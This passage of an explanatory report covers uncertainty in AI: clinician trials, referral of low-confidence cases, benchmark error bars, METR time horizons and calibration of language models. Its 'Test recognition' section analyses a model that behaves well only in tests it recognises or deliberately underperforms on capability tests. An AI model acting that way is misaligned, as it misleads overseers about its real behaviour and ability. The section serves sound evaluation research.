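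Specialists, too, can struggle with the cases a model gets wrong. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a 2025 study of a gullet condition called Barrett's oesophagus, found that examiners had been less confident in the cases where wrong advice from an AI led them to change a decision for the worse. The AI's assessments were also often unstable in these cases. A warning from the AI that the case was hard would have repeated what many of these examiners already knew.

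### Lists that grow with doubt

A system can show a set of possible answers instead of a score, with a longer set when the model is less certain. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a randomized trial with 450 paid participants. Some identified objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, some picked the emotion in Reddit comments, and others classified names in sentences from Wikipedia. For each task, one group had no help, one always saw the model's three most likely answers, and one saw a set built by conformal prediction. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often.

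| Task | Model's first answer right | Average conformal set | Gain over the top-three list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 1.68 answers | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 2.49 answers | 0.4 |
| Names | 91.1% | 1.82 answers | 0.7 |

The last column gives the accuracy gain in standard deviations. All three gains were statistically significant, which is good evidence that a list of varying length helps more than one of fixed length.

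The trial is weaker evidence that people use the model's uncertainty. The conformal sets were also shorter on average, and they helped most when they contained a single answer and so showed no uncertainty. Showing only the model's top answer with its probability might have worked as well, but the trial had no such group. In a follow-up on emotions, Cresswell and colleagues made the sets slightly longer, averaging 2.77 answers, and accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%.

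The model alone scored 67.2%, higher than both. It also beat the assisted participants at classifying names. People did better than the model only on the photographs, where they beat it even without help. When the model was poor at recognising an object, such as a bucket or a battery, its sets tended to make people worse at recognising it.

Participants picked an answer from the conformal set about as often as they had been told it would contain the right one. With the photographs, for example, the stated figure was 94% and they picked from the set 95% of the time. Their trust seems well calibrated, but choosing an answer outside the set helps only when the set is wrong, and people need knowledge of their own to recognize those cases.

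### Clinicians and warning lights

Doctors often have relevant knowledge of their own, so they should benefit more from reported uncertainty than people recruited online. The most encouraging result comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 physicians. Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of these recommendations. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average verdict of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other half, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

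The trial can't separate the effect of the light from that of the benchmark figure. It also made errors unusually common, and warning lights, like the ECG device's alerts, are less often justified when the problem is rare. For example, a light might turn red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 89% of red lights are justified, but if 5% are wrong, only 30% are. A busy doctor might start to ignore the red lights.

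An uncertainty score can also be low when the model is wrong. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells with help from a model that displayed its uncertainty. They agreed with the model in 12 of the 30 responses where it was wrong, and the paper concludes that scores don't prevent overreliance. But half of the wrong predictions had a low uncertainty score, so experts who followed the scores perfectly would have accepted the wrong answer in 15 of the 30 responses. The overreliance may therefore be due more to the model's confident errors than to experts ignoring warnings.

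Some clinicians rely on AI too little. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports a 2025 experiment in which dermatologists who had started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's correct one only 10% of the time. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 86% of the time. These doctors would benefit from a signal that persuaded them to switch when the model was probably right, which a warning that the model may be wrong would not do.

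The format of an uncertainty estimate matters even when its user is another program. *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026) gave an AI agent the output of a model that reads chest X-rays. The agent did not use raw uncertainty scores. When it received a simple flag for a high risk of error instead, its confident misdiagnoses on unreliable findings fell from 8.5% to 2.7%. This weakens the case for reporting a number and letting each hospital choose its own threshold, because a flag requires someone to choose the threshold for them.

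Participants in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) felt significantly less confident in their decisions when a forecast came with its uncertainty, and adding the forecast's past performance didn't significantly restore their confidence. Lower confidence isn't necessarily bad, since a planner who learns that tomorrow's demand is hard to predict ought to feel less sure and might call in an extra nurse. But it doesn't show whether staffing got better or worse.

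Direct evidence on intervals is not yet available. UCSF's *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems* is the registered plan for a trial in which about 100 clinicians will diagnose patients with chest pain or breathlessness, with and without 95% intervals around an AI's predictions. Half the predictions will be deliberately misleading, so the trial should show whether an interval helps clinicians recover from bad advice.

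### Which cases should go to a person?

These results suggest that a reported estimate can improve a decision in two ways. The person who sees it may have information that the model lacks, such as how a patient looked on arrival. Or the system may abstain when its estimated uncertainty is high, so that people can concentrate on those cases. Abstention also depends on what people know, because handing over a case helps only if the reviewer is more likely than the system to get it right.

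Suppose an AI handles 1,000 scans a day and makes 100 errors. A specialist reviewing the same scans would make 96, but not on the same ones:

| AI's confidence | Scans | AI's errors | Specialist's errors | Errors avoided per 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 700 | 14 | 35 | −3 |
| Medium | 200 | 36 | 16 | 10 |
| Low | 100 | 50 | 45 | 5 |

If the hospital has time for 100 reviews a day, the obvious policy is to send the specialist the 100 scans with the lowest confidence. That cuts the total from 100 errors to 95. Sending 100 of the medium-confidence scans instead cuts it to 90, because many of the low-confidence scans are too blurred for anyone to read. To get the most out of a limited number of reviews, the hospital should rank the scans by

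(AI's chance of error) − (specialist's chance of error),

and confidence scores give only the first term. For the second, it needs a record of how well its specialists do on each kind of scan.

With time for 300 reviews, the specialist could take all the medium- and low-confidence scans, and the total would fall to 75 errors, fewer than the AI or the specialist would make alone. More reviews than that would add errors, and the total would go back up to 96 if the specialist reviewed everything and always overruled the AI.

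Verboom, Kroes and colleagues tested a policy of this kind on Dutch breast screening records in *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident* (2025). According to Healthcare in Europe, the AI declares an exam normal, or recalls the woman for more tests, only when it is confident, and otherwise two radiologists read the exam as usual. The dataset contained 41,469 exams of 15,522 women, including 332 cancers that radiologists had found at screening and 34 found between screenings, according to The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI Approach With Uncertainty Quantification for Mammography Reading*. *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* reports that radiologists would still have had to read 61.9% of the exams, with cancer detection and recall rates similar to those of ordinary double reading.

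This is the clearest case here of an uncertainty estimate that could change what happens next, because the AI's confidence determines who reads the exam and nobody has to interpret a score. However, the test used past records from a single Dutch region between 2003 and 2018. A new scanner could change how often the AI is confident and how often its confident readings are correct.

It could also overwhelm the reviewers. In the invented hospital, 100 reviews at five minutes each fill about one specialist's working day. If a new scanner lowered the AI's confidence on many scans, so that 300 a day needed review, the specialist would have 100 seconds for each. The hospital could let the extra scans wait, which could delay treatment, or let the AI decide them, which would defeat the purpose of abstaining. It should choose between these options before a queue forms. It should also monitor the number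 of referrals each day, since a sudden rise may be the first sign that the scans have changed.

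## Error bars on language model benchmarks

Most people choosing a language model keep no record of its mistakes, so they compare scores on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found error bars "noticeably absent" from traditional question-and-answer benchmarks. AI companies would print the highest score in bold without necessarily testing whether the lead was due to chance.

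Miller, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, proposed treating a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary population of similar questions. The variance of a model's average score is then

[Var(x) + E(σ²)/K] / n,

where n is the number of questions, K is the number of times the model answers each one, x is its chance of getting a particular question right, and σ² is the variance of its score on that question from one attempt to the next. Var(x) reflects luck in the choice of questions, and E(σ²)/K reflects luck in the answers. Asking the same questions again reduces only the luck in the answers.

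### Two kinds of accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is accuracy on a fixed benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, which is accuracy on similar questions. For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed, so Var(x) drops out of Miller's formula.

In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, which makes Var(x) 1/12 and E(σ²) 1/6. With 200 such questions, the 95% margins in percentage points would be:

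| Attempts per question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±5.7 | ±6.9 |
| 10 | ±1.8 | ±4.4 |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±4.0 |

With unlimited attempts, an evaluator would know exactly how well the model does on these 200 questions, but its accuracy on similar questions would still be uncertain by 4 points. Benchmark accuracy is the right measure for a developer checking whether an update has made a model worse at a fixed set of company tests. A law firm that wants to know how a model will handle its contracts needs generalized accuracy, which helps only if those contracts resemble the benchmark questions.

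Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics. According to NIST, the intervals on GPQA-Diamond were wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy, and some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The simplest method, which divides the standard deviation of the results by √n, gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy, but its intervals for benchmark accuracy were much too wide.

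Suppose two models answer the 200 questions ten times each and score 52% and 48%. The margin on the 4-point difference is ±2.5 points for benchmark accuracy, so the first model is clearly better on this test. For generalized accuracy the margin is ±6.2 points, so the lead could be due to chance. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question, which reduces the margin if the same questions are hard for both. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls to ±4.7 points, and the evaluator would still need about 280 questions for a 4-point lead to be significant.

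Margins like these assume that the questions are independent, but questions about the same passage of text aren't. On the reading test DROP, Miller found that accounting for this dependence tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34.

### Estimating how hard each question is

Keller and colleagues also recommend a *generalized linear mixed model*, a statistical tool that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. It estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. In its simplest form, the chance p of a right answer follows

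ln[p/(1 − p)] = a − d, where d ~ N(0, s²).

Here a is the AI model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. The method assumes that difficulties follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. An AI model with an ability of 2 gets a question of average difficulty (d = 0) right 88% of the time and a question of difficulty 2 right half the time. Its generalized accuracy is the average of p over the bell curve, which is about 78% if s is 2.

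On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to simpler methods, with narrower intervals. This extra precision, which depends on extra assumptions, can change a conclusion. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a mixed model to recheck a comparison of human and AI reviews of scientific papers. The evidence that the top-rated human reviewer was more often correct than GPT-5.2 went from borderline (p = 0.046) to strong (p < 0.001).

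An evaluator can also use the mixed model to decide how to improve a test. A group of AI models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning questions. One set, "Penguins in a Table", is about simple tables of data, and the other, "Formal Fallacies", is about whether arguments are logically valid. The AI models were more consistent from one attempt to the next on the penguin questions than on the logic questions, but varied more from question to question. By Miller's formula, repeating the test narrows the interval more for the logic questions, while the penguin set benefits more from new questions.

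NIST also found that the difficulty labels question writers gave GPQA-Diamond's questions were only weakly related to how hard AI models found them. A model that correctly answers questions labeled hard may therefore still fail some labeled easy.

### Forty-nine out of fifty

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them (98%). The paper gives no interval, but it warns that each AI system attempted the full set only once and that another run might produce a different score.

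The usual way to calculate an interval assumes that average scores follow a bell curve:

0.98 ± 1.96 × √(0.98 × 0.02/50) = 0.98 ± 0.039.

A symmetric interval around a measured accuracy of 98% runs from 94% to 102%, but accuracy cannot exceed 100%. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) includes a checklist for researchers that warns against symmetric error bars for this reason. The Wilson formula gives an interval of 89.5% to 99.6%, so the true failure rate on problems of this kind could be anywhere from about one in 250 to one in ten.

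Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) criticise the bell-curve method in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the bell curve for large samples. Miller had recommended the method for tests with many questions, but companies increasingly use small, specialised tests. In simulations with 100 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that the method's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson's method or a simple Bayesian one. For 49 correct answers out of 50, the Bayesian interval is 89.6% to 99.5%, nearly the same as Wilson's.

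The shortfall is much worse for strong models on short tests. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 98% and the test has 50 questions. The model gets all of them right 36% of the time, and the bell-curve method then gives an interval of 100% ± 0, which excludes the true accuracy. Across all possible scores, the method's 95% interval contains the true accuracy only about 64% of the time, compared with about 92% for Wilson's interval.

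Small tests are also poor at ranking models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 of the physics problems. Astra solved the same 46 and three more, and those three are the only evidence for its lead. If two equally good models differed on three problems, one of them would solve all three a quarter of the time.

Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. They then consulted the experts who had supplied those problems and found that the experts' solutions contained subtle errors and Astra was right. Before that correction, even a properly calculated interval would have been centred on too low a score.

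### A thousand clean safety tests

Safety testers often hope to see no failures at all. If a model fails with probability p each time, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

1. (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
2. n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 1,000 tests without a failure, a failure rate of 0.3% is still possible. At that rate, a million similar requests a day would produce about 3,000 failures daily. Ruling out a rate above one in a million, with the same confidence, would take about 3 million tests without a failure.

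The tests also have to be independent. If the 1,000 prompts were 20 requests, each worded 50 ways, and the model responded the same way to every wording of a request, there would be only 20 independent trials, and the upper limit would be 14%.

The bell-curve method is useless here, because with no failures it gives an upper limit of exactly zero.

### How long a task can an AI complete?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It has collected 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and rates each by how long it takes a skilled person. A research note from METR (2026) gives the curve it fits to each model's results, which is equivalent to

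p = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β].

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The *50% time horizon*, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. For example, a model with a 12-hour horizon and a β of 0.6 would succeed at 82% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks.

METR makes an interval by resampling task families, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refitting the curve each time. This accounts for similarity between tasks in the same family, much as resampling whole fingers would have done for the fingerprint test.

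The intervals are very wide for capable models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. No task was longer than 30 hours, so the upper limit depends on extrapolating well beyond the data. METR had measured how long people took on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

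Adding tasks can narrow the error bars. When METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and roughly doubled the number of long ones, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But models improved faster than the test did. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

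The published intervals also don't account for the choice of curve. METR's note gives the example of Opus 4.6, which sometimes failed at very easy tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model never failed at a task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now better. Failures at easy tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, which raises the estimate for long tasks. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. METR points out that most such choices give estimates within the existing intervals, but mainly because the intervals are so wide.

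The human times are uncertain as well. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that including this uncertainty widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

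Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, challenge METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. They fitted a mixed model to METR's data without that assumption. Human time was still a good guide to difficulty overall, but difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need for the same tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, a difference that an interval in hours doesn't show.

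A horizon is also a poor guide to any single task. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its chance of success on most of these tasks was therefore close to 0 or 100%, rather than 50%.

### Scores without intervals

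METR publishes its intervals, but people who quote its results often leave them out. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the length of tasks AI could complete had doubled every four months, without giving a range. It also repeated MIT Technology Review's observation that people often misinterpreted the original plot. Omitting the range matters less for a doubling time, which is fairly stable, than for a claim that a model "can do 12-hour tasks".

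Even people who see the intervals can misuse them to compare models. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, close to the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6, but it would be wrong to conclude that the newer model may be no better. The two models attempted the same tasks, so comparing them task by task could be much more precise than using the intervals, which METR calculates separately for each model.

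There is little evidence on how often AI companies include intervals in *system cards*, the reports they publish with new models. Keller, Steed and Bergman write in a NIST blog post, *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, that some presentations of benchmark results omit error bars and that many reports comparing models ignore uncertainty, but they give no counts. Where a company states the number of questions, readers can calculate a Wilson interval themselves.

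NIST is also drafting voluntary guidance, called AI 800-2. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the draft in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft's three parts cover choosing a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's 2023 framework, also voluntary, already recommends reporting uncertainty. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document for evaluators that refers readers to AI 800-2 for tests of AI agents. The NAAIMES document does not cover how to interpret results, which is where a reader is most likely to mistake benchmark accuracy for generalized accuracy.

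### Errors that no interval includes

A confidence interval accounts for random variation from sampling. Other errors can bias the score, and a larger test then gives a narrower interval around the wrong number.

**Leaked questions.** Suppose a model saw 300 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions during training, and it answers all of those correctly but only 70% of the rest. Its score is 79%, with an interval from 76.4% to 81.4%, which excludes its true accuracy on new questions. One remedy is to keep the questions secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a NIST scheme, announced in July 2026, that tests models on data their developers can't see.

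It can be hard to tell whether a leak has happened. When METR removed the publicly available tasks from its set, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. The drop suggests a leak, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on those tasks. METR suspects instead that the model is good at the kind of optimisation problem that several of them involve. Chandra and colleagues can't rule out a leak of the physics problems either, because some of the experts used AI tools while solving them.

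**Unrepresentative tasks.** Generalized accuracy is accuracy on questions like those in the benchmark, which a user's work may not resemble. Chandra and colleagues found many of their experts through personal contacts and asked for problems with easily checked answers, so the 98% doesn't extend to choosing a good research question. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring. In follow-up work, AI agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. METR's November update included the task of designing new AI evaluations, which had no automatic score, and its staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

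*Elicitation* means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through suitable instructions, tools and time. Poor elicitation makes a capable model look weak. On one physics problem, Opus 5.5 repeatedly reached its output limit and gave no valid answer with web access, but solved the problem without it. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a blog post, criticised METR for not testing models with Claude Code and Codex, the programs through which many engineers use them. METR now lists both among its options. When judging whether a model is dangerous, underestimating its ability is worse than overestimating it, and with poor elicitation the true ability may lie above the whole interval.

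**Test recognition.** A model may behave differently when it recognises that somebody is testing it. Suppose it always behaves well in tests it recognises, and it recognises a share r of them. Only the other n(1 − r) tests provide any information about how it behaves in normal use. If it passes all n tests, the rule of three becomes

p ≈ 3 / [n(1 − r)].

If a model passes all 1,000 tests but recognises 90% of them as tests (r = 0.9), the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.3% to 3%. If it recognises every test, the upper limit is 100%. The results look the same in all these cases, so a tester has to estimate r from other evidence, such as whether the model's written reasoning mentions a test. That evidence gives only a minimum for r, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. On a test of ability, a model could deliberately do badly, and the results would then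 understate its ability.

Running more tests of the same kind helps only if the model fails to recognise some of them. If it recognises 99%, a tester needs 100,000 clean tests to reach the limit that 1,000 would provide if it recognised none. It would be more efficient to make the tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use, for instance by building them from real requests.

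## Confidence stated by language models

A confidence interval around a benchmark score describes a model's average performance, but a user usually wants to know whether one answer is right. Developers can get a confidence score for a single answer from a language model in several ways. These scores can all be written as percentages, but they refer to different events, and some have little to do with whether the answer is true.

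### What is the percentage about?

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The product of the probabilities of the tokens it chose is the probability that it would write exactly that text, not the probability that the text is true.

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents. Suppose a model asked for the ball's price gives "10 cents" a probability of 50%, "$0.10" 30% and "5 cents" 20%. The first two are the same answer in different words, so that answer has a combined probability of 80%, even though it is wrong.

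Longer sentences also tend to have lower probabilities. A sentence of 30 tokens, each with a probability of 97%, has a probability of only 40%, even if every alternative wording means the same thing. Some methods correct for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which here is 97%, but that figure is not the probability of any event.

Other methods try to get closer to the truth of the answer:

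| Method | What the number measures |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | How likely the model is to write this exact text |
| Agreement among repeated answers | How often the model gives an answer with the same meaning |
| Probability of "True" | How likely the model is to write "True" when asked whether its answer is right |
| Stated percentage | The chance of being right that the model writes down |
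| Probe of internal activity | How much the model's internal activity resembles its activity on answers that people marked right |

To measure how well a model's answers agree, a developer asks it the same question perhaps ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. DNV's *A Practical Guide to Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* warns that such methods measure how consistently a model responds, not whether its knowledge is reliable; a model that has firmly learned something false will repeat it.

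A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity, using answers already marked right or wrong. It can detect uncertainty that the answers don't show. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a very small model whose repeated answers to a maths question agreed on a wrong answer, while its internal state was close to a pattern associated with uncertainty. But a probe learns the standard used to mark its training answers. If only exact matches with the reference answer were marked right, it will predict exact matches. Most customers can't use a probe because they reach the model over the internet and never see its internal activity.

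Users can ask a language model to state its confidence as a percentage. The model generates that percentage as text, just as it generates the answer, so "80%" should be treated as a probability only if someone has checked that answers with that label are right about 80% of the time.

### Why models guess

A *hallucination* is a plausible but false statement. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was asked to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

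Part of their explanation concerns the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the text is a good estimate of how much remains unseen. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

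This result assumes that the model is calibrated in the unusual sense that its probabilities match how often texts occur, rather than how often claims are true. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never hallucinate, but it would imitate the training text poorly. Later training can move a model away from imitation, and OpenAI's summary of the paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, stresses that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain.

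The other part of the explanation is that most tests reward guessing. Suppose a model can reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it abstains on those 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, it averages 70 points and 30 wrong answers, which carry no penalty. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave an answer containing a hallucination. Developers choose and tune models by such scores, so they favour models that guess.

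Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error. A right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Answering pays when this is above zero:

1. p > (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)
2. p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t
3. p − pt > t − pt
4. p > t

With t = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. The paper gives 2 at one point, which is a mistake. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. At 70% it loses 0.2 points on average, so it should abstain. In the example above, guessing the 40 doubtful answers would now lower the score from 60 to −20. Kompa and colleagues proposed the same rule for medical AI, with a different scale for the points.

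An evaluator can then vary t and check whether the model abstains more often as the penalty for errors rises. Kalai and colleagues call this *behavioural calibration*, and it doesn't require the model to state a percentage.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a follow-up in *Nature*, tested the idea on four models with 4,326 factual questions. As a safeguard, each model answered every question twice, checked whether its answers were consistent, and abstained if they weren't. For GPT-5, the published scores imply that this cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14% of all questions, while right answers fell from 49% to 42%. The safer version would therefore rank lower on an ordinary accuracy leaderboard. When the question stated a penalty of 1 point for errors, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 and also improved the other three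 models' scores.

The comparison of two smaller models is even starker:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini in the first test. But when both models were instructed always to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. The difference in the first test came from how often they guessed rather than how many questions they could answer.

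The models remained overconfident even when the penalty was stated. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four larger models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right.

Developers can also reward abstention during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" can significantly reduce wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. Choosing the right reward for a general-purpose assistant remains hard. A wrong guess about the load limit of a lift should carry a larger penalty than one in a pub quiz, but users rarely say how sure they want the assistant to be.

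### Are current models calibrated?

Models taking Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields, must also state their confidence. Scale AI, one of its makers, reports a *root-mean-square calibration error*. Unlike the expected calibration error, this measure squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, then takes the square root. In mid-2025, most models had an error above 70%, and none had an accuracy above 30%.

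The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives Scale AI's figures from February 2026. The last column below, calculated from those figures, adds each model's calibration error to its accuracy. The sum is the highest average confidence the model can have stated, because the calibration error is always at least as large as the overall gap between average confidence and accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
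|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 50% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34% | 46% | 80% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 32% | 49% | 81% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 67% | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6% | 83% | 89% |

The best calibration errors had fallen to around 50%, but some of that improvement may come from higher accuracy rather than lower stated confidence. A model that always states 95% confidence has a calibration error of 89 points if it is right 6% of the time and 49 points if it is right 46% of the time. Gemini's figures would fit such a model. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro must have stated lower confidence on average, but it was still far too high.

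Errors in the exam's answer key may also make models look more overconfident than they are. FutureHouse, a research organisation, suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the key's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. A model that confidently gives the right answer where the key is wrong is scored as overconfident.

Calibration error also doesn't measure hallucination, as the *Nature* paper points out. A model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a perfect calibration error of zero. Abstention scores are more useful here. AA-Omniscience, a factual recall test run by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, has a main index that deducts a point for each wrong answer and gives nothing for abstaining. Among models from autumn 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable has the highest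 accuracy, at 68%, so its index implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and abstained on only about 10%. Gemini hallucinated much less. Its accuracy was no more than 66%, so it answered at most about 12% of the questions wrongly.

On easier material, a stated percentage can be informative. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models for a confidence from 0 to 100 after they had searched for an answer. In the easier of two conditions, Claude Fable 5 gave 97 of its 123 answers a confidence of 90 or more. Their average confidence was 94.5%, and 94.8% of them were right. In the next group down, 20 answers had an average confidence of 86%, but only 13 (65%) were right, with a 95% interval for that accuracy of 43% to 82%. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90 or more, so its ratings give a user little help in telling right answers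 from wrong ones.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Two had a better Brier score than the human tester, but several did worse than a calibrated random guesser. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and newer models weren't always better than older ones, so a buyer can't infer a model's calibration from its accuracy or release date.

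Predicting success on a task that nobody has yet done is harder still. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated. For the remaining 87, the model's average stated chance was 61.7%, and it settled nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time.

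The percentages were still some use for ranking the 87 open conjectures, of which the model settled nine. The *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, was 0.714, compared with 0.5 expected from random ratings. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures it rated 75% or higher and five of the other 70. This is suggestive but not conclusive, since random ratings would put at least four of the nine successes in the top 17 about 7% of the time. Several of the conjectures also shared a method of proof, which makes the evidence weaker. A mathematician could reasonably use the ratings to decide which conjectures to try first, but not to estimate how many the model will settle.

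### What readers infer from the wording

Chatbots seldom attach a percentage to an answer, so readers judge it by how it sounds. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information about the model's confidence is lost this way. They recruited 301 people online and gave each 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o trivia questions. Participants estimated the chance that each answer was right without seeing the model's own probability.

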